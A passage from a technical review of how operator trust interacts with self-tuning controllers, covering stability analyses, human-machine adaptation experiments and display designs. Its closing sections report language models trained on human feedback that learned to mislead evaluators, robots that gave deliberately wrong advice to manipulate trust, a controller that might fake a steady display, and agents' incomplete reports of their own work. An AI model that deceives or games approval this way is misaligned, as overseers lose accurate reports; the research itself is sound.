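| Original example | 13.5% | 60.7% |
| The operator notices half of the warnings | 36.8% | 77.9% |
| Warnings come in bunches of four, at the same average rate | 60.7% | 88.2% |
| A warning helps only if it comes at least two weeks before the limit | 16.5% | 74.1% |

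Halving the operator's attention has the same effect as doubling the retuning speed, since both halve the expected number of warnings that the operator notices. An operator who watches a trusted controller less often and also lets it retune faster therefore misses more warnings for both reasons. Bunched warnings give the operator fewer chances to act, because four alarms in one afternoon provide only one. The last row combines chance with delay, and the delay hurts the fast controller more because two weeks is a large part of a five-week crossing.

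Warnings are also likely to become more frequent as the margin shrinks. If their rate rises steadily from 0 at the start of the stretch to 0.2 per week at the limit, the chance of reaching the limit without one is unchanged, but the warnings come later. At the slower speed, 61 per cent of plants would get through the first half of the stretch without a warning, compared with 37 per cent at a constant rate.

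A quiet period is weak evidence of safety when the controller moves fast. Suppose an operator thinks the plant is equally likely to be in the dangerous stretch, where it gives 0.1 warnings a week on average, or to have a generous margin and give none. By Bayes' rule, 20 quiet weeks lower the probability of danger from 50 to 12 per cent. Five quiet weeks, which is all the faster controller allows, lower it only to 38 per cent. The cooling plant operator who raised the ceiling after a quiet month had therefore learned rather little from the lack of warnings.

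The effect of the adaptation rate κ depends on what limits the loss of margin. If the operator has already raised the ceilings, the controller can use the new room as fast as it retunes, and a fourfold increase in κ makes the loss about four times as fast. In a runaway, the growth of trust also limits the loss, so retuning ten times faster shortened the doubling time in the joint model only from 93 to 50 days. If the time to cross the last stretch shrinks in the same proportion as the doubling time, a 13.5 per cent chance of crossing without a warning rises to about 34 per cent. A limit on the retuning rate therefore protects most when a controller has just received new authority.

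The calculation covers only retuning that uses up margin. Where retuning restores it, a slow controller leaves the plant exposed for longer.

### A pilot with a reaction delay

Stability research in flight control addresses the same question, but with delays of fractions of a second, because the person is steering rather than supervising. In *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues derive the conditions under which a pilot with a reaction delay and an adaptive controller remain stable together. Related papers differ in what they allow to change.

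| Work | Person | Controller | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucelen and colleagues | Fixed response with a delay | Adapts | Not modelled |
| *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* | Fixed response with a delay | Adapts | Not modelled |
| *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* | Adapts, with a delay | None apart from the pilot | Not modelled |
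| Habboush and Yildiz | Adapts, with a delay | Adapts | Not modelled |
| Williams and colleagues | Intervenes according to trust | Fixed in the example | Changes |

Yucelen and colleagues split the problem into two loops. In the inner loop, the adaptive controller makes the aircraft follow a reference model. An argument like the one for the quantity V shows that the difference between the two stays bounded whatever the pilot commands. But the reference model itself follows the pilot's commands, and the pilot reacts to the aircraft, so the two could still drive each other to ever larger movements. The outer loop, made up of the pilot and the reference model, determines whether that happens. It is linear apart from a bounded input, and it is stable if every root λ of this equation has a negative real part:

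det(λI − A₀ − A_τ exp(−λτ)) = 0

The matrix A₀ describes how the pilot and the reference model respond to their present states, A_τ describes how they respond to their states τ seconds ago, and I is the identity matrix. Neither A₀ nor A_τ contains the adaptation rate or the unknown properties of the aircraft. The stability limit therefore depends on the pilot and the designer's choice of reference model, and tuning the adaptive law cannot change it.

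Applying the condition to the reference model from the earlier two-gain controller, which is a derivation made here, gives a simple case. Let the model's output obey yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3h, where *h* is the pilot's command, and let the pilot command *k* times the error seen τ seconds ago. The equation is then λ + 3 + 3k exp(−λτ) = 0. If *k* is below 1, the loop is stable at any delay. If *k* is above 1, the longest delay it can take is:

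arccos(−1/k) / (3 √(k² − 1))

The loop stays stable with delays of up to 2.9 seconds at a gain of *k* = 1.05, 0.40 seconds at *k* = 2 and 0.16 seconds at *k* = 4. With a pilot whose reaction delay is 0.3 seconds, it would be stable at a gain of 2 and unstable at 4.

Yucelen and colleagues prove a similar result for pilots with one input and one output. A pilot gain below 1 is necessary for stability at every delay, but not always sufficient, so they check the remaining condition numerically. They apply this to the pitching motion of a Boeing 747 flying at about 12 kilometres. With a pilot gain of 0.5 or 0.95, the loop was stable at every delay, but at 1.05 some delays made it unstable. For one controller design, the flight was stable with a delay of 0.2 seconds and unstable with 0.5 seconds. For the same design, the loop was stable at a pilot gain of 4 and unstable at 5.

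They also varied how heavily the design penalised large elevator movements. With some pilots, the loop was stable under light and heavy penalties but not under intermediate ones. The elastic quadrotor study found a similar irregularity using the same root condition. The system was stable with the study's simulated operator, which had a gain of 0.59, a lead time constant of 0.41 and a delay of 0.2 seconds. However, the stability map contains a small isolated unstable patch near a gain of 0.6 and a time constant of 0.07. Testing a few typical operators could easily miss such a patch.

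Both results assume that unknown quantities in the adaptive controller's model are its only imperfection. Fast dynamics missing from the model can make the inner loop unstable, and then the separation between the loops fails. Both results also assume that the pilot's response is constant, but trust could plausibly change it. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* notes that people tend to make high-gain corrections in tasks that demand more attention. A pilot alarmed by a warning may therefore correct harder, and the loop would then tolerate less delay at the worst moment. None of these studies tested this.

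### Pilots who adapt

*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* describes a pilot who adjusts their own gains by a rule like those used in adaptive controllers. The model includes no adaptive controller, so only the pilot adapts. The pilot tries to make the combined pilot-aircraft system behave like McRuer's crossover model. According to the main theorem, if the pilot's reaction delay is below some maximum, all signals stay bounded and the tracking error shrinks to zero.

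In the experiment, 11 students at Bilkent University used a joystick to keep a simulated vehicle on a moving target. After 70 seconds the vehicle's dynamics changed. In one case its gain rose by half and its natural response slowed by half. The researchers tested three types of vehicle, each with a sudden and a gradual change. In all six conditions, the model's output did not differ significantly, on average, from the participants' output.

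That test is weaker than it looks because the average keeps the sign of each difference, and the target was a sum of sine waves that moved equally to both sides of zero. A model that never moved the joystick would also produce an average difference near zero, because the participants' left and right movements largely cancel out. The plotted comparison is better evidence. With the model in the loop, the vehicle's path almost always stayed between the participants' highest and lowest paths, and close to their mean. This comparison still describes the group of 11 people more than any one pilot.

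In the model by Habboush and Yildiz, both the pilot and the controller adapt. An earlier version left out the pilot's reaction delay, which limited its use. With the delay included, the pilot has to predict where an aircraft with changing dynamics will be when the command takes effect. If the delay stays below a maximum value, the errors stay bounded but may not reach zero.

The maximum delay shrinks as the pilot learns faster. With the pilot's two main learning rates both equal to *g*, one constant set to 1 and a small term ignored, the bound on the delay is proportional to 1 / (1 + 2g²). A pilot with *g* = 1 can then tolerate a third as much delay as one with *g* = 0. But the bound on the tracking error also shrinks as *g* rises, so a pilot who learns slowly tolerates longer delays but follows the target less closely. The proof gives only a sufficient condition, and real pilots may stay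 stable at delays well beyond the bound.

The speed of the controller had the opposite effect in their simulation. The 747 was unstable without control, the pilot had a delay of 0.3 seconds, and after 35 seconds the elevator lost 40 per cent of its effect. With a controller learning rate of 1, the aircraft followed the pilot's commands well. With a rate of 0.01, it followed them much less closely, and the commands swung rapidly between their limits. The controller was compensating for a real fault, and slow retuning left much of the compensation to the pilot, so slower retuning was not safer for this aircraft. However, the simulation had no human participants and covered only one fault and two learning rates.

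### Trust with intermittent updates

The framework by Williams and colleagues is the only one of the five that includes trust. It has five connected parts, including the commander, the autonomous system and the two interfaces between them. Information crosses an interface by event-triggered sampling, in which the sender transmits a new value only when it differs from the last one sent by more than a threshold. The commander can therefore work on something else while little changes. Updates in the two directions can happen at different times.

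Between updates, the operator and the controller each act on an old value, which has much the same effect as a delay. The framework's stability result covers this case and shows that, under the stated assumptions, the system approaches a set of states from any starting point and small disturbances stay small. This result is closer to the trust loop than the pilot results are, but, like a loop gain below 1, it does not show how much margin is left in those states.

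Event-triggered updates would avoid missed warnings if the system could measure and report its margin. With a threshold of 0.05, a margin falling from 0.2 to zero would trigger reports at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, whether it fell by 0.01 or 0.04 a week. Even a slow decline would trigger them, because the system compares each measurement with the last reported value rather than with yesterday's. The reports would come five weeks apart at the slower rate but only about nine days apart at the faster one.

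## What experiments with people and adapting machines show

How fast a controller retunes can also change what an operator does, because a fast controller reacts to a decision while the operator is still watching. The joint model of trust and margin leaves this out, because its rates don't change where the settled states lie. But in experiments where a person and a machine adapted to each other, how fast the machine adapted changed where the two settled.

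### Two costs and one bar

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each, whom they recruited online. Participants moved a cursor between the left edge of a window (−1) and the right edge (+1), trying to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. At the same time a machine chose a number that also affected the bar, but participants couldn't see that number. With *h* for the person's action and *a* for the machine's, each side had a cost to minimise:

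- Person: h²/2 + 7a²/30 − ha/3 + 2h/15 − 22a/75 + 12/125
- Machine: a²/2 + h² − ha

The bar's height was the square root of the person's cost. That cost is 0 when *h* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.7, but the machine's cost is 0 when *h* and *a* are both 0, so the person and the machine can't both have their best outcome.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own action alone. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found that pairs of people mostly settled into Nash equilibria in physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. People who played both sides themselves, using two hands, found cooperative solutions instead. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by choosing the action that works out best for it, knowing how the other side will respond.

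The table shows the outcomes that the theory predicts for this game under different conditions. The costs follow from the two formulas.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
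| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Seven adaptation rates

In the first experiment, the machine reduced its own cost by gradient descent, 60 times a second:

new a = a − α (a − h)

Each person played two 40-second trials at every adaptation rate α (0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1), in random order. At α = 0 the machine's action stayed at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the person's latest action. At the rates in between, the machine's action moved towards the person's, closing half the gap in nearly four seconds at α = 0.003 and in about a tenth of a second at α = 0.1.

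Suppose both actions are at −0.2 and the person tries moving to −0.1. If the machine hardly reacts, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, and the person moves back. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, and the person does better by continuing until both actions reach 0.2. The cost functions are the same in both cases, but the person learns something different from the same small test.

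As this reasoning predicts, the typical outcome moved from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate to the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. At α = 0, the average action was within 0.2 standard deviations of the Nash value and more than four from the Stackelberg value. At the fastest rate, it was within 0.1 of the Stackelberg value and more than three from the Nash value. The machine's action was fixed at its Nash value when α was 0, so the result there shows only that people can minimise a bar when the machine's action is constant. The shift at the rates in between is better evidence for the prediction.

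The shift also shows that participants did not treat the machine's action as fixed. If they had, and had always moved in the direction that reduced the bar under that assumption, they would have ended at the Nash equilibrium at every rate.

An operator who raises the gain ceiling in the cooling plant is in a similar position. If the controller takes weeks to use the higher gains, the operator sees almost nothing happen and may raise the ceiling again. If it retunes within minutes, the operator can judge the ceiling by its full effect on the pressure. Faster retuning would help the operator find the flattest pressure line, but it wouldn't protect the margin.

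### Machines that learn how people respond

In the second experiment, the machine set its action a from the person's action h by the rule a = Lh + ℓ. It played pairs of 20-second trials that differed only in ℓ, measured how much the person's action changed, and then chose the *L* that was best against that reaction. It did this ten times. The theory predicts that *L* will rise from 1 to about 1.35, closing roughly half of the remaining gap each time. The final rules did not differ significantly from the prediction, but the final actions did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Learning how people reacted did not help the machine. At the predicted end point, its cost is more than double its starting value, and the person's cost is a quarter lower.

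The third experiment used the rule a = Lh and pairs of trials with slightly different values of *L*. The machine compared its own cost in the two trials and moved *L* in the direction that lowered it, with no model of the person and no access to the person's cost. The theory predicts that *L* will fall from 1 to 5/11, or about 0.45. At that value, the person's best action is exactly 0, which is the machine's optimum. Moving the cursor either way makes the bar larger, so the person is doing as well as the rule allows, but their cost is 0.096, up from 0.080 at the start.

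People moved about four fifths of the way from 0.2 to 0, ending at an average action of about 0.04, judging by the effect sizes that Chasnov and colleagues report. They found no significant difference from 0 (P = 0.07), but this is weak evidence that people reached 0. The test statistics fit a sample of about nine people, not 20, and a deviation of this size would have been significant with 20. The steering itself looks robust, since it happened again when the machine started with *L* = 0, when the researchers gave it other optima to aim for, and when they replaced the quadratic costs with a different formula.

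A self-tuning controller could steer an operator in this way without representing trust. Suppose the cooling plant's controller is scored on cooling over several months, and it varies how strongly it retunes in the days after the operator raises a ceiling. If operators raise the ceiling again sooner after a visible improvement, strong retuning will score better in the long run, and the controller will settle on it. This extrapolates from a cursor game. It also requires a score that covers the operator's later decisions, and a controller that only compares one day's pressure errors with another's has no such score.

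Participants had no safety margin to lose, and Chasnov and colleagues did not measure trust. Participants did rate their workload and success afterwards, and their median success rating was −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). But the ratings combine all three experiments with their repeats under the other cost formula, so they don't show whether people the machine had steered felt less successful.

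### More information, worse choices

The information people see also affects where they end up. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the game so that the person and the AI each controlled two numbers. In this version, they compared two displays, with 30 people using each. One was a circle that grew with the person's cost. The other was a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, in which lighter dots marked positions where the cost would be lower if the AI's action stayed the same.

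With the circle, faster adaptation again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium and reduced their cost. With the grid, the trend was similar, but people ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle rate of 0.01 their cost went up. Isa and colleagues suggest that the dots drew people towards the Nash equilibrium. The dots showed the next instant correctly but left out the AI's reaction. Even at the Stackelberg equilibrium, the dots towards the Nash equilibrium look lighter.

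However, the experiment also used different sampling rates for the two displays, 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the AI updated once per sample, as in the published algorithm, it adapted 2.5 times more slowly in real time with the grid at any given rate. Slower adaptation also moves people towards the Nash equilibrium, so the display may account for only part of the effect.

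A margin display could mislead an operator in the same way. In the cooling plant, suppose the gain is 1.5 and the operator raises the ceiling to 2. A display that calculates the margin from the present gain would still show 0.75, but the margin will fall to 0.5 once the controller raises the gain to the new ceiling.

### Controllers that retune to their operator

*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) describes a shared controller for a road-maintenance vehicle with a mechanical arm. A person moves the arm while the automation steers the vehicle. The controller repeatedly estimates how strongly the person corrects errors and recalculates its own response to match.

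In a two-minute simulation, the operator's response to the main error fell from 3.16 to 0.72 halfway through, as it might with fatigue. The controller retuned every second and did more of the work, and the arm's tracking error was about a tenth of the error with a fixed controller. The combined system remained stable, and the slowest-fading disturbances decayed at a rate of 0.31 per second. This rate would be 0 at the edge of instability, so it roughly measures the stability margin. The controller can calculate it while running, provided its model of the operator is right.

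This kind of retuning could hide an operator's decline, since performance holds up while the person contributes less. Varga's simulation does not include trust, so it can't show whether the operator would notice. He also tried the controller with a person at a joystick, and the plotted paths show more accurate tracking than with the fixed controller. But he gives no statistics for participants and leaves a study with many people to future work.

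Such estimates can form quickly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports an experiment in which 20 people worked with a robot that estimated what each of them was trying to minimise. In the plot for a representative participant, the estimate levelled off in about 20 seconds. In the robot-swarm experiment by Williams, Chapman, Little and Manzie, disturbances to trust mostly took minutes to halve. If those speeds held for one person and one machine, the controller would finish adapting before trust had changed much. In the joint model, a trusting newcomer then ends up with a thin margin.

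### Trust in systems that take authority or feedback

Trust research has mostly studied changes in machines other than self-tuning. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed people's ratings of trust in automation that could change its own level of authority and make decisions itself when time was short. They consider such automation necessary for safety but note that people may not accept it. Their automation takes authority, whereas in the cooling plant the operator grants it. The change they studied is also in who decides, and the controller's settings can stay the same.

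Operators may trust a controller less when it learns from their corrections. In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether it got better, got worse or stayed the same. However, the groups differed both in how much correcting they did and in whether they believed the system was learning from it.

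In the first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in 90 images, over three rounds. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, and others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Within each group, some people were told that the system would update itself from their feedback, and a 45-second pause between rounds made this more believable. The system never updated, and it was right 80 per cent of the time in every round.

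Believing that the system learned made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. This is a fairly weak test of belief, because people who heard that the system was learning only mildly agreed that it used their feedback correctly (4.7 out of 7 on average). People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, though this accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. According to the paper's abstract, feedback lowered trust in this kind of task, but that conclusion is based on the 2020 data.

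Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Participants gave no feedback, corrected the system's answers, or both corrected the answers and edited the list of words that explained each one. The system was again right 80 per cent of the time in every round. The amount of feedback did not significantly affect trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

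| Experiment | True accuracy | Perceived accuracy over three rounds | Effect of feedback on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in images (107 people) | 80% throughout | Fell | Not significant |
| Textbook passages, fixed order (144 people) | 80% throughout | Rose | Not significant (P = 0.43) |
| Textbook passages, varied order (94 people) | 80% throughout | Rose | Not significant (P = 0.23) |

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. Redrawing a box repairs an obvious mistake, so people remember the mistake. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, and people may feel more like they are teaching the system to think as they do. But perceived accuracy also rose among people who gave no feedback on the passages, so giving subjective feedback can't explain that rise. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including how easily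 people can spot a mistake.

For the joint model, the drift in perceived accuracy matters more than the small effects of feedback. People's estimates changed during sessions averaging between 11 and 24 minutes, although the system did not. Perceived capability, *c*, may therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the controller's record. In the joint model, even a small overstatement of capability can push a plant into a state of high operator trust and a thin margin.

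Honeycutt and colleagues also cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. An operator who keeps lowering the pressure target on hot afternoons, and finds each morning that the controller has not adapted to these changes, might lose trust in it for the same reason, even though the pressure is steady.

### The missing experiment

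None of these experiments measured trust in a controller that was actually retuning itself while a known margin was at risk. Such an experiment may exist in a field that uses other terms. The table also includes Rittenberg and colleagues' study of an aid whose reliability changed.

| Study | Does the machine change? | Adaptation rate varied? | Trust measured? | Margin at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
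| Chasnov and colleagues | Yes, in response to the person | Yes | No | No |
| Isa and colleagues | Yes, in response to the person | Yes | No | No |
| Varga | Yes, in response to the person | No | No | Stability calculated in simulation |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | No, but some participants think so | No | Once, at the end | No |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Yes, on a fixed schedule | No | Yes | No |

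The antenna from the earlier example would make a good test process, because a simple formula gives its phase margin at every gain. Each participant would supervise a simulated antenna while doing a second task, such as subtractions. They would set a ceiling on the gain, and the controller would raise the gain towards it. The screen would show how far the antenna lags behind the satellite. When the gain is high, occasional jumps in the target would make the antenna overshoot, which an attentive participant could take as a warning. Participants would earn money for a small lag and lose much more if the antenna became unstable.

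The experiment would vary whether the controller retunes slowly or quickly and whether the screen shows the margin. Isa and colleagues' grid suggests that the display should show the margin at both the present gain and the ceiling the gain is heading toward.

To find out whether the loop amplifies changes in trust, the researchers could give half of each group one brief fault near the start and measure whether the resulting gap in trust between the two halves closes. Suppose that trust and margin both move at 0.43 per trial, roughly the trust rate in Lee and Moray's pasteurising plant, and that the gap starts at 0.05. With a loop gain of 0.10, the rough estimate from Lee and Moray's equation, the gap would practically disappear within ten trials. With a loop gain of 1.15, it would first shrink to about half, because the margin would not yet have responded, and then double about every 23 trials,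 reaching about 0.12 after 50 trials. Another group, with a fixed-gain controller, would show how quickly the gap closes without retuning.

A gap of 0.12 is hard to detect if people's trust ratings vary a lot. With an invented standard deviation of 0.2, a common rule of thumb gives about 45 people in each half of each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The four combinations of speed and display would then need about 360 people, and the fixed controller another 90. That is several times as many as in any of the experiments above, although longer sessions would help by giving the gap more time to grow.

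Near the end, the researchers could add 0.2 seconds to the antenna's delay without telling the participants. The loop would then be unstable at any gain above about 3.9, so a participant with a ceiling of 3 would keep control and one with a ceiling of 5 would probably lose it. Recording who loses control would measure safety directly, however the researchers define margin.

The results could go against the joint model in several ways:

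- Participants may not raise the ceiling as their trust grows. Retuning would then have no new room to use, and the loop would be broken at the step for which the field evidence is thinnest.
- Fast and slow retuning may lead to different settled states even when the model predicts only one. Chasnov and colleagues' results make this plausible, and it would mean that the model needs to include what people learn from the controller's reactions.
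- People who can see the margin may use up more of it than people who can't, because they know how much is left. Rasmussen's account of risk compensation allows for this.

The researchers would also need to ask about trust without making people more attentive than usual. They could ask some participants after every trial and others only at the end, then compare how often each group notices the overshoots. A session of an hour or two can't reproduce months of uneventful operation, and most volunteers would not know that a high gain reduces the margin. Repeating the experiment with a smaller group of control-room operators would show whether that knowledge changes the result.

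## Designs that keep trust and retuning in balance

In the joint model, a designer can change how the controller looks to the operator, *c*(*m*); the margin the controller moves toward, *M*(*r*); the operator's self-confidence; and the rates at which trust and margin change. The evidence for each remedy comes from related problems, because no published experiment seems to have tried one on the whole loop. The calculations below are this report's own and use the model's invented numbers.

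### Showing the margin

An operator who can see *m* doesn't have to judge the controller by its pressure line alone. Suppose the operator gives a weight *v* to the displayed margin and the remaining weight to the record. With the strong reward, perceived capability becomes:

c = (1 − v) × [0.2 + 1.5 (0.9 − m)] + v·m

Losing margin still improves the record, but it now also lowers the displayed number. The table shows the loop gain at a reliance of 0.5 and the margin at which the plant settles, with self-confidence still at 0.74.

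| Weight on the display, *v* | Loop gain | Settled margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.78 or 0.42, depending on the start |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

A weight of about 8 per cent is enough to remove the tipping point, or 28 per cent if self-confidence falls with disuse. With a weight above 60 per cent, the loop corrects itself.

The display can also bring a settled state that lies beyond the limit back within it. In the joint model's worst case, the operator had a self-confidence of 0.4 and the plant headed for a margin of −0.23 without any runaway. The plant instead settles at a margin of 0.13 if that operator gives the display half the weight, and at 0.31 if they give it full weight.

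These benefits depend on a correct display. If the pressure swings at a gain of 3 and a sticking valve lowers that limit to 2, a display that still uses the old limit will show a margin of 0.5 at a gain of 2, when the true margin is 0. This false margin gives the operator one more reason to trust the controller. Operators may also give up margin more readily once they can see it. With a weight of 0.2, the loop gain stays below 1 unless the display makes operators give up margin at least 30 per cent more readily as their trust grows.

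Operators may also ignore the display. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, had 15 people use a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The screen showed estimates of the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness and, when trust was too high, a fixed warning to verify the output. On 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where the warning appeared by itself, estimated trust did not change. It also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 times the answers got worse. The study had no control group, and its trust estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted each answer, so it would have missed small changes of mind. Still, a message such as "margin 0.42, down from 0.60 in March" gives operators something to check, which a fixed warning does not.

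The controller should probably not be the only source of the displayed margin. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of the reports that AI agents write about their own work, found that the reports mentioned about 9 per cent of the actions the agents had carried out and concentrated on outcomes. A self-tuning controller has a related weakness if it calculates the margin from the same process estimate that it uses to choose its gain, because an error that makes the gain too high also makes the displayed margin too generous.

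### Remaining control capacity

Eraslan and colleagues use capacity for maneuver, the range an actuator has left before it reaches its limit. Measuring it requires no process estimate. If an elevator accepts commands of up to 3 units and receives a command of 2.25, a quarter of its capacity remains.

In one experiment, 15 people used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on a moving target. A fixed-gain autopilot flew until a fault made the aircraft respond later and more slowly. A sound then signaled the participant to take over. It came immediately, 5.5 seconds after the fault, or 1.1 seconds after the fault, the point at which remaining capacity was changing much faster than in normal flight.

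| After the fault | Tracking error | Rise in error over the first 10 seconds | Remaining capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone (simulation) | 478 | not given | 8.92 |
| Person, alerted at once | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| Person, alerted by the capacity signal | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |
| Person, alerted after 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |

The capacity signal gave the smoothest handover. Its overall tracking error was practically the same as with an immediate alert, given standard errors of about 15 on the averages. In a milder version with three participants, the timing made little difference to the handover.

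The autopilot tracked worst but had the most capacity left, because it hardly used the elevator to deal with the fault. A large reserve can therefore mean that a controller is doing too little. The capacity figures also exceed the maximum that the published formula and settings allow, so at best only their order is informative.

Participants in this experiment never saw the capacity. They heard a sound at a time the researchers had calculated beforehand, using a rule that responds to unusually rapid change. A controller that uses up its last 0.2 of margin over several weeks would not trigger that rule. Capacity also doesn't measure stability. At a gain of 2.9, the cooling plant's valve might sit in the middle of its travel with plenty of range left, while a slight extra delay would make the pressure oscillate.

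In another experiment, ten of the same people supervised an adaptive autopilot that flew a simulated F-16 throughout. Two faults reduced the effect of the aircraft's control surfaces to 20 and then 15 per cent. The screen showed the remaining capacity, how well the aircraft followed its path, and how far the autopilot had relaxed that path. Participants used a lever to choose a number from 1 to 20. A higher number kept the commands further from their limits but made the aircraft follow the original path less closely.

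On a scale where 1 is the desired reserve, the participants' settings left 1.16, the adaptive autopilot alone left 0.92, and an autopilot with the number fixed at 50 left 0.81. After the faults, the altitude error rose by about 0.005 with the participants' settings and by 0.10 with the fixed one. But 50 is far outside the participants' range, so these results don't show that people did better than a well-chosen constant would have. In training, the participants had also learned the best setting for each fault severity, and a coloured line on the screen showed how severe each fault was.

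The arrangement could still help with the trust loop, because it changes *M*(*r*). The operator leaves all control to the autopilot but still decides how much margin it keeps, so high reliance need not mean a thin margin. In the cooling plant, one lever could lower the gain ceiling and the pressure target together. But an operator who sees only a steady pressure may leave that lever at its least cautious setting, so the lever needs a margin display beside it.

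### Automation that responds to trust

The automation can also estimate the operator's trust and adjust what it shows. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon, Reid and Jain built such a system for a simulated search of buildings. Before entering each building, participants chose light armour, which took 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which took 7. Participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70 per cent of the time. At low transparency it gave only its finding and recommendation, at medium transparency it added a sensor reading, and at high transparency it also showed seven thermal images from inside.

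The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which plans actions when the important states can only be inferred. The states here are trust and workload, each either high or low. The system infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to decide. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, who each searched 45 buildings. High transparency, which included images that let people catch the robot's mistakes, was the most likely to move people from high trust to low in three of the four combinations of recommendation and previous experience.

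The researchers then calculated policies that choose the level of transparency to balance good decisions against quick ones. When good decisions counted for more, the policies showed the thermal images to people whose estimated trust was very high. Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions, compared these policies with fixed levels. High transparency gave the best decisions, while low and medium transparency gave the fastest. The adaptive policies fell between the extremes on both measures. They offer an adjustable compromise between accuracy and speed, but none was better than every fixed level at both.

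The fitted model also hardly separates trust from behaviour. People in the high-trust state followed the recommendation 98 per cent of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it more than 99 per cent of the time. Inferring trust from behaviour works when a person makes 15 decisions in a few minutes. But the operator of the cooling plant may adjust the ceilings once a month and may leave the controller on for reasons unrelated to trust, so an estimator would have little evidence of trust.

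In the joint model, this kind of automation changes *c*(*m*) only at some levels of trust. Suppose the screen shows the margin only when trust is above 0.8, and the operator then judges the controller by the margin alone. The tipping point at a trust of 0.65 remains. Above it, trust rises to 0.8 and stays there, and the margin settles at 0.49 instead of 0.42. A permanent display with a weight of only 0.2 gives a margin of 0.63. Showing the margin only at high trust keeps the screen simpler, but the display appears after much of the margin has been lost.

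Adjusting a system to trust also adds another feedback loop, which can itself become unstable. Wang (2018), in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems*, identifies this risk when a person steers a robot remotely and estimated trust changes the strength of the commands and of the forces the person feels. The remedy there is to make the components passive, meaning that they never give out more energy than they take in. Connecting passive components produces a passive whole, which is stable. The method suits forces and velocities, but it wouldn't transfer directly to the cooling plant because a gain ceiling carries no energy.

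### When a machine gains from being trusted

A system that measures trust can also learn to raise it without becoming more trustworthy. Some language models trained to win people's approval show a similar effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised approval of the models' answers by 9.4 and 6.0 per cent in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 per cent in programming, while correctness barely improved. After training, people were more likely to confidently accept wrong answers. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, so the problem was largely what the reward measured.

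A controller scored on the operator's trust would have a similar incentive to make the pressure look steady. It could raise its gain to flatten the pressure line, which reduces the stability margin, or it could smooth the line on the screen without changing anything in the plant. Even a slight overstatement of the controller's capability can leave the operator's trust high while the margin is thin.

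Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, point out that a robot can exploit its user's trust when their objectives differ. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advised a person at 15 sites whether to wear protective gear. They assumed that a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends, so the robot learned to give wrong advice when trust was low. Around the middle of the trust scale, this produced a reinforcing loop in which low trust made it worthwhile for the robot to lower trust further. When the simulated person ignored distrusted advice instead of reversing it, the manipulation disappeared.

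Guo and colleagues corrected most of the behaviour with a bonus for gaining trust, which the robot received only when its recommendation matched what the person found at the site. When trust started high, the bonus barely raised the mission cost. When it started low, the average mission cost rose from 768 to 833 in one condition, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. Near the end of the mission, when little future bonus remained, the robot could still mislead the person. The study had no human participants, and few operators routinely do the opposite of what a controller advises. Requiring a correct recommendation is the useful part of the design, because the robot gets no bonus for trust it gains by being wrong.

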